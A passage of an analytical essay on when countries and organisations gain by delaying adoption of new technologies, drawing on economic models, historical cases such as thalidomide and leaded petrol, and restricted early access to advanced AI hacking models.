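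The best reply is that the choice of partners should depend on how many people rely on their software. A small hospital has nobody to check Windows for flaws, and doesn't need anyone if Microsoft does it well. Fifty organisations whose products run on billions of devices can do more for hospitals in a few months than 50 hospitals could. Choosing partners this way doesn't help with custom software built for a single hospital or ministry, which no partner has a reason to examine.

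Letting a government choose who gets access, as some critics would prefer, could also leave defenders without it. The American order in June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from defenders as well as attackers, and Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the concern behind it. The company argues that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a law could also define who qualifies for early access. Security teams can now apply to Anthropic for the more capable versions, which is fairer than waiting for an invitation, but the company still decides who gets them.

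Kapoor and Narayanan worry more broadly that if restriction gains only a few months, a government that wants more time will have to go further, perhaps by licensing model releases or banning open-weight models. They would rather see effort go into resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, through security testing for schools and power grids and rewards for people who report flaws. They point out that for years anyone has been able to download free automated tools that find flaws far faster than people do, and that defenders made these tools a normal part of their work.

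Toner largely agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, who accept that limiting access might help in the short run. But attackers and defenders adapt at different speeds. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to change their habits, and they acknowledge that an attacker can skip that process. A hospital can't, so a few extra months are more valuable to the hospital than to the attacker, even if limiting access can never provide more time than that.

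### Countries with neither access nor time

The expanded programme included organisations in over 15 countries, but well over a hundred others may have had none. Attackers abroad can use AI against these countries even if they use little of it themselves.

Fixes to shared software do reach other countries. A phone in Lagos gets the same security update as one in London, as long as its maker still supports it and its owner can afford the data. But Nigerian banks and ministries also run systems that nobody outside the country has checked, and the early release gave those systems no head start.

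Open-weight models offer another answer, because a security team in Nairobi can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without anyone's approval. Fasano and colleagues grant that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.3's predecessor to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

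An open-weight model also reaches the team in Nairobi and the people attacking it on the same day. The team would get a head start only if Anthropic or another company gave it access while the model was still closed. By June, Anthropic had announced about 200 places in its programme. It says it intends to extend the programme much further geographically, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

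## When waiting for other countries' experience pays

A country that lets others try a new technology first can avoid some of its harms, but it goes without the benefits while it waits. Keeping thalidomide off the American market was clearly worth it, but critics of the FDA thought its caution in general did patients more harm than good. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, starting with decisions such as whether to clear a forest. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on that work, a delay is worth something only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to undo, and more information will arrive during the delay.

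Few studies estimate how much waiting is worth. A study of forests in Costa Rica, cited in the chapter, found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that uncertainty mattered less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest was worth to people in other countries. With AI, economists disagree mainly about the last condition, which is whether information arrives while people wait or only when they use the technology.

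### If evidence comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to stop pupils using chatbots even after it became clear that the pupils were learning less.

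Their key assumption is that people learn about the danger simply as time passes, however few industries use the technology. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. The chance that it is disastrous falls to about 8 percent after 20 uneventful years and 3 percent after 40.

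An industry should switch to the new technology when:

**gain from using it this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × the resulting loss**

At the start, the two chances multiply to only 0.5 percent, but the loss is permanent and can equal many years of output. The industries with the least to lose should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as the estimated danger falls. If output grows by 2 percent a year with the old technology and 2.6 percent with the new one, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if growth with the new technology is 3.8 percent.

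In the model, people should adopt a more capable technology more slowly, partly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, so the possible loss grows along with the possible gain. A technology that will bring large gains for centuries also loses little of its value if people start using it a few years late.

This result depends heavily on how much the future counts. Acemoglu and Lensman discount it by 4 percent a year, barely more than the 3.8 percent growth rate. At those rates, the most dangerous industry would lose about 2,050 times its present yearly output if it could not switch back. A 5 percent discount rate would cut the loss to about 370 times that output. The case for gradual adoption is more robust than the figure of 60 years, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions. When the possible damage is smaller than the industry's output, faster growth is a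 reason to adopt sooner.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government could slow them down with a tax set separately for each industry, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks small.

### If evidence comes only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that waiting may reveal nothing about whether a technology is safe. In the model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology, so it stays at zero for as long as nobody uses it.

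Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally important periods, but may also do harm of 4 in each. If people could learn nothing from using it, they should use it only when the chance of harm was below 25 percent. At 30 percent, using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But that trial shows whether the technology is harmful, and 70 percent of the time people can safely keep using it, which adds an average of 0.7. The trial gains 0.5 overall. With these figures, the technology is worth trying as long as the chance of harm is below 40 percent.

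This assumes that people can stop using the technology if it proves harmful. If they can't, the best choice in the model is for only part of the economy to adopt at first. With a 20 percent chance of harm, the possibility of learning lowers the best initial share from the whole economy to about two thirds. With a 28 percent chance, it raises that share from zero to about 43 percent.

Gans calls the other kind of learning "lab learning" and accepts that it works for medicines and building materials. It works less well when a technology's effect depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might discourage students at first and later tutor them individually, and a short test would not reveal both effects.

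Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can often recognise a technology's misuses before it is widespread, but they agree that early adoption might also help people learn. How much people can learn before adoption probably depends on the harm. The UK's AI Security Institute can measure a model's hacking ability on simulated networks before anyone else has used the model, but no laboratory test can measure what ten years of chatbots do to a school system.

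The two models also fit countries in different positions. A follower can watch the leading country use a technology, so it gets evidence over time without using the technology itself, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The leader has to learn from its own use, as Gans assumes. When a technology reaches every country at once, every country is in the leader's position. Neither model includes this change in position, because each has only one government or planner.

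Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. Some side effects, for instance, appear only when many people have used a technology for a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how far a company can expand a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how its interests differ from society's. A city could apply such a cap to driverless taxis by counting the cars, but it would be much harder to apply one to an open-weight model, which anyone can copy.

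### Ten countries and an unknown harm

A simple example shows how much a follower can gain by waiting. Ten countries are considering a technology over the next 20 years. It brings each country that uses it a benefit of 1 a year, but it may also do each of them harm of 4 a year. If it does, people discover the harm after three years of use anywhere, and every country then stops using it.

If all ten start at once and the technology is harmful, each loses 3 a year for three years. If nine wait for those three years while one goes ahead, the nine avoid that loss:

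**9 countries × 3 years × (4 − 1) = 81**

If the technology is safe, they have given up three years of benefits for nothing:

**9 countries × 3 years × 1 = 27**

Waiting is worthwhile when the chance of harm, p, is above 25 percent, because p × 81 then exceeds (1 − p) × 27. At exactly 25 percent, using the technology would bring no net benefit on average.

Now suppose the harm continues for ten years after people stop using the technology, as it might with a slow poison. By waiting, the nine countries also avoid 9 × 10 × 4 = 360 of later harm, so they avoid 441 in total. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 6 percent.

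The wait must also be long enough for the harm to show. The last two rows of this table assume that it takes eight years of use to appear:

| Harm | How long the nine wait | Loss avoided if harmful | Benefit lost if safe | Waiting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends when use stops | 3 years | 81 | 27 | 25% |
| Lasts ten more years | 3 years | 441 | 27 | 6% |
| Lasts ten more years, takes eight to show | 8 years | 576 | 72 | 11% |
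| Lasts ten more years, takes eight to show | 3 years | 81 | 27 | 25% |

In the last row, the nine countries start using the technology five years before anyone discovers the harm, so they suffer the lasting damage anyway. Their only gain is that they use a harmful product for three fewer years.

The example also assumes that one country's experience is enough to reveal the harm. Suppose the harm is so rare that detecting it takes the equivalent of 30 years of use in one country. Ten countries that start together would find it in three years. If only one country started, it would not find the harm within 20 years, and the other nine would learn nothing by waiting. This is Gans's argument applied to countries.

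Finally, the example assumes the harm stays in the country that uses the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI can do harm outside the country where it was developed. Suppose the harm from each country's use spreads evenly over all ten. A country then suffers only 0.4 a year from its own use and gains 1, so it benefits from using the technology even when everyone knows it is harmful. If all ten use it, each has a net loss of 3 a year. A country that waits while the other nine go ahead suffers 3.6 a year and gets no benefit.

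### Who goes first?

Each of the ten countries would usually prefer that another country run the trial. Take the version where the harm appears after three years and lasts for ten more, with a 40 percent chance that the technology is harmful. The country that goes first gains 20 if the technology is safe and loses 49 if it isn't, so on average it loses 7.6. Each country that waits gains 10.2 on average, because it adopts the technology only if it proves safe. Together the ten would gain about 84 on average from the trial, but no country has a reason to volunteer. The other nine could solve this by paying the first country less than 1 each, which would cover its average loss.

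Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from something, here information, without sharing the cost of producing it. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, show how this can waste time when each company waits to see whether others will invest. In the worst case they all wait, nobody learns anything and the economy stays in recession. Gans also expects countries to produce too little of the evidence that others could use.

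Free-riding doesn't always stop people from experimenting. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) models players who keep experimenting because they expect everyone else to stop if one of them does. This expectation prevents free-riding entirely when evidence builds up in small steps, but may fail to when a single success can settle the question. The model leaves out sudden bad news, such as the discovery that a drug deforms babies. In a laboratory experiment the paper cites, people took turns experimenting instead of cooperating in the way the model allows.

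Climate policy also offers some evidence against free-riding, which should be common there because every country benefits when one cuts its emissions. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that countries' efforts tend to rise together, and attributes this to governments learning from one another whether green policies work and make economic sense. Cheaper solar panels could also lead many governments to act at once, without any of them learning from the others.

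The first users of most technologies didn't need persuading. Americans bought cars because they wanted them and could afford them, and nobody had to pay them to go first so that countries such as Uruguay could learn from their experience. AI also has plenty of users, but countries may do too little careful measurement and run too few trials of new rules. Australia is paying for a two-year survey of its age limit, and any government can read the results for free.

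Countries may also try rules that are little use to others. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two districts, each choosing a policy to test. Each picks one that suits its neighbour less well, so that the neighbour has to run its own experiment. If a central government will later impose one policy on both, each district has a reason to develop a policy that could be chosen, and the two may pick more similar ones. But if the government imposes a common policy before either district has experimented, it has no tested policies to choose from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists less experimentation with rules among the drawbacks of international coordination.

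For waiting to help, the pioneer's results also have to be public. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) examines players who can see what others try but not the results. A player may then keep experimenting so that others think it has succeeded and experiment too, which lets it learn from them. Even when nobody intends to mislead, outsiders can mistake continued use for evidence of safety. Thalidomide, for example, was still on sale in Germany long after it had begun to harm children.

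A trial doesn't have to cover a whole country. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator either allow a product outright or require a trial on a limited number of users before deciding whether to release or withdraw it. They argue that taxing the expected harm would work less well, because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else and the regulator can't see what developers believe. A trial is valuable only if people can still withdraw the product afterwards, and a small trial won't reveal harms that occur only when everyone uses the product.

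Guerreiro and colleagues describe Anthropic's Project Glasswing as this kind of trial, though its main purpose was to give defenders time to make repairs.

A follower country can learn things from a small trial at home that it can't learn from abroad. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) argues that a company that only waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own offices. A health ministry is in a similar position if its hospitals have different records, staff and patients from those abroad.

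### The nine cases compared

The followers in this table are countries, except in three rows. For television and Facebook, they are the cities that got television late and the colleges that got Facebook late. For state AI laws, they are other American states as well as countries. For Mythos, they are the organisations that got early access.

| Case | Length of delay | Could followers see the harm? | Did they act earlier than the leader? | Did the harm spread? | What they learned |
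|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory laws | 37 years (Prussia) to 109 (Japan) after Britain's first Act | Yes | Prussia did, judged by the size of its industry | No, but price competition did | To limit ages and hours; much later, to pay inspectors |
| Cars and leaded petrol | Cars 39 years on average, and longer to become common; leaded petrol much less | Crashes yes, lead poisoning hardly | Some did, such as Thailand on seat belts and India on lead | Mostly no | Tested rules, but deaths peaked no lower |
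| Thalidomide | About four years (United States) | Only once doctors had found the cause | Yes | Only through tablets bought abroad | That the drug was dangerous, when the FDA was already holding it up |
| Television and Facebook | Several years; up to two and a half | Only in statistics | No | Perhaps to friends without accounts | The size of some effects, long afterwards |
| AI chatbots | None in access, about two years in use | Mistakes yes, long-term effects no | Too early to tell | Some harms, such as fraud | Little before launch |
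| Late AI releases in Europe | 28 days to about 11 months | Privacy faults yes, long-term effects no | Not because of evidence from abroad | Some harms | How to negotiate with AI companies |
| Age limits and state AI laws | None for the technology; almost eight months for Australia's first results | Evasion yes, effects on health not yet | Ten governments moved before the results | Some harms | That age checks were weak; almost nothing from Colorado |
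| Driverless taxis | Six years so far (London) | Yes, in crash reports | Yes, Britain passed its law before the cars came | Crashes no, software faults possibly | How often the cars crash |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Four to seven months | Yes, in tests | Yes | Yes | Which flaws to repair |

Longer delays did not generally lead to more learning. Followers had the most time with factory laws and cars, but the most successful delay was the American wait of about four years on thalidomide. By the standards of the ten-country example, thalidomide was close to an ideal case for waiting because the harm was permanent, patients could take other sleeping pills, and the evidence arrived before the wait ended.

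Leaded petrol also did lasting harm, so the case for waiting was strong. But most countries began using it early and carried on for decades after the warnings. In the ten-country example, a country that waits out the first three years of a harmful technology saves 9. A country that starts at once loses an extra 51 if it ignores the discovery and continues for the remaining 17 years, so acting on the evidence saves more than five times as much as waiting.

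Governments may be getting worse at using such evidence, at least in the United States. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied how 602 state policies spread from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it. This could have been because states learned from their neighbors or because neighboring states had similar needs. Since then, the best predictor has been whether states run by the same party have adopted it.

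Among a smaller set of policies that economists had evaluated, DellaVigna and Kim found that party politics had become more important whether or not a policy worked. One example is the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 percent after that, yet the states that held out tended to be Republican and to have more people who would have qualified. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that states copied successful children's insurance schemes, but that study ended in 2001, so both findings may be right for their own periods.

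Some governments have learned quickly from others that got a technology at the same time. The other Australian states, for example, had had cars for as long as Victoria when they copied its seat-belt law. Countries that all have AI can learn from each other's rules in the same way, but only when a rule's effects show up quickly.

Of the AI cases, driverless taxis come closest to the old pattern, because the harm is visible and mostly local. The Mythos partners instead used their delay to make repairs. Acemoglu and Lensman's and Gans's models leave out this use of a delay, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their own speed limit still works when a slower rollout gives people time to make a technology safer.

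Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of a delay from the other differences between them. With thalidomide, for instance, the harm was visible and a regulator had the power to refuse the drug, and either condition might have been useless without the other.

Older technologies mostly did harm where people used them, but several of the AI cases involve harm that can cross borders. Even a government that would use a delay well therefore has less to gain from one.
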